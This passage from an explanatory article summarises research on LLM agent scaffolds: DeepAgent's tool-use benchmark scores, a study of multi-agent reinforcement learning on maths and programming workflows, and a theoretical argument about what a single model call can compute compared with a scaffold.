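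The table gives average scores on five tool-use benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results. All four systems ran on the same 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and received the relevant tools in advance.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 52.6% |
| CodeAct | 55.8% |
| DeepAgent before training | 68.7% |
| DeepAgent after training | 72.0% |

DeepAgent lets the model call tools while it reasons instead of in a fixed cycle of separate steps, and a helper model condenses long results. Most of the improvement came before any new training. Training added 3.3 points on average and slightly lowered the score on one benchmark. Some of the training tasks came from ToolBench, one of the five benchmarks.

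### Training the roles together

Developers can also train every role of a workflow at once. Each role then receives the same reward, which depends on whether the final answer was right, so the training has no direct way to know which role deserves the credit. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, tested whether this beats training one agent. They trained three workflows on maths and programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The roles either shared one small set of trainable weights or had a set each. These are the maths scores for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with separate sets:

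| System | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 31.2% | 50.9% |
| Orchestrator, three workers and a synthesiser | 32.1% | 55.5% |

All three workflows beat the single trained agent, but they made more model calls. The researchers therefore also ran each workflow with the model they had trained alone in every role. This control matched or beat the trained voting and orchestrator workflows. Only the generator and evaluator with separate weights beat it, at all three model sizes on maths and at the two smaller sizes on programming.

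Even that gain came largely from extra tokens. Each maths answer could have at most 5,120 tokens, and many were cut off. The evaluator learned to send unfinished answers back, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every cut-off answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, and a single trained agent with a higher token limit closed most of the gap.

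Sharing weights slowed learning in the roles that solved the problems, because the training averaged the error over the tokens of each output and so counted a one-line verdict as much as a long solution. Zeng and colleagues ran each setting once and did not match compute. They also did not test tools or long tasks, which might give separate roles more to learn.

### What a single call cannot compute

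Training that can teach a model a loop might also teach it to do in one call what a scaffold does in many, but Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) argue in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that a model of the same size as the scaffolded one sometimes can't learn this. In their example, the model must decide whether a route exists from one town to another on a map of $N$ towns joined by one-way roads.

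1. The model only has to say whether a direct road runs from one given town to another, which is a simple lookup.
2. The scaffold keeps a list of the towns it has reached. It asks about the roads out of each one and adds any new towns to the list until it finds the destination or runs out of roads. This takes at most $N^2$ questions.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it does a fixed number of rounds of parallel work however large the map is. Computer scientists call the problems that such a computation can solve $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Finding routes is among the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$, and a widely believed conjecture holds that $\mathsf{NL}$ is not contained in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.
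4. A short chain of thought does not help. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input, there are few enough possible texts that a fixed-depth computation could check them all at once.

If the conjecture is true, no such model can solve every map in one call with short reasoning, even though it can answer every question the scaffold sends it. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not cover the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. In one of the paper's experiments, on 20-step arithmetic problems, a model that wrote out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well as a scaffold, while models trained on much shorter chains did much worse.

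Gai and colleagues also trained a model to imitate a scaffold directly. They put Qwen3-1.7B in a scaffold that collects many attempts at a competition maths problem and merges them in stages, then fine-tuned the same model on the records. The scaffold reached 43.6% with 85 calls, and the trained model reached about 36% in a single reply, up from 31% before training. Increasing the number of trainable weights added only 2.2 points. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of records closed the gap, and with smaller scaffolds the 1.7-billion-parameter model recovered most of the gain. A larger model can therefore learn to do without a scaffold that a smaller one needed, but a developer can also put a scaffold around the larger model.

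That second scaffold may have to be bigger. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs, did not clearly improve with a merging scaffold of up to seven calls. It improved clearly only with a much larger one, whose full record would have been more than five times as long as the context window the researchers had considered for training.
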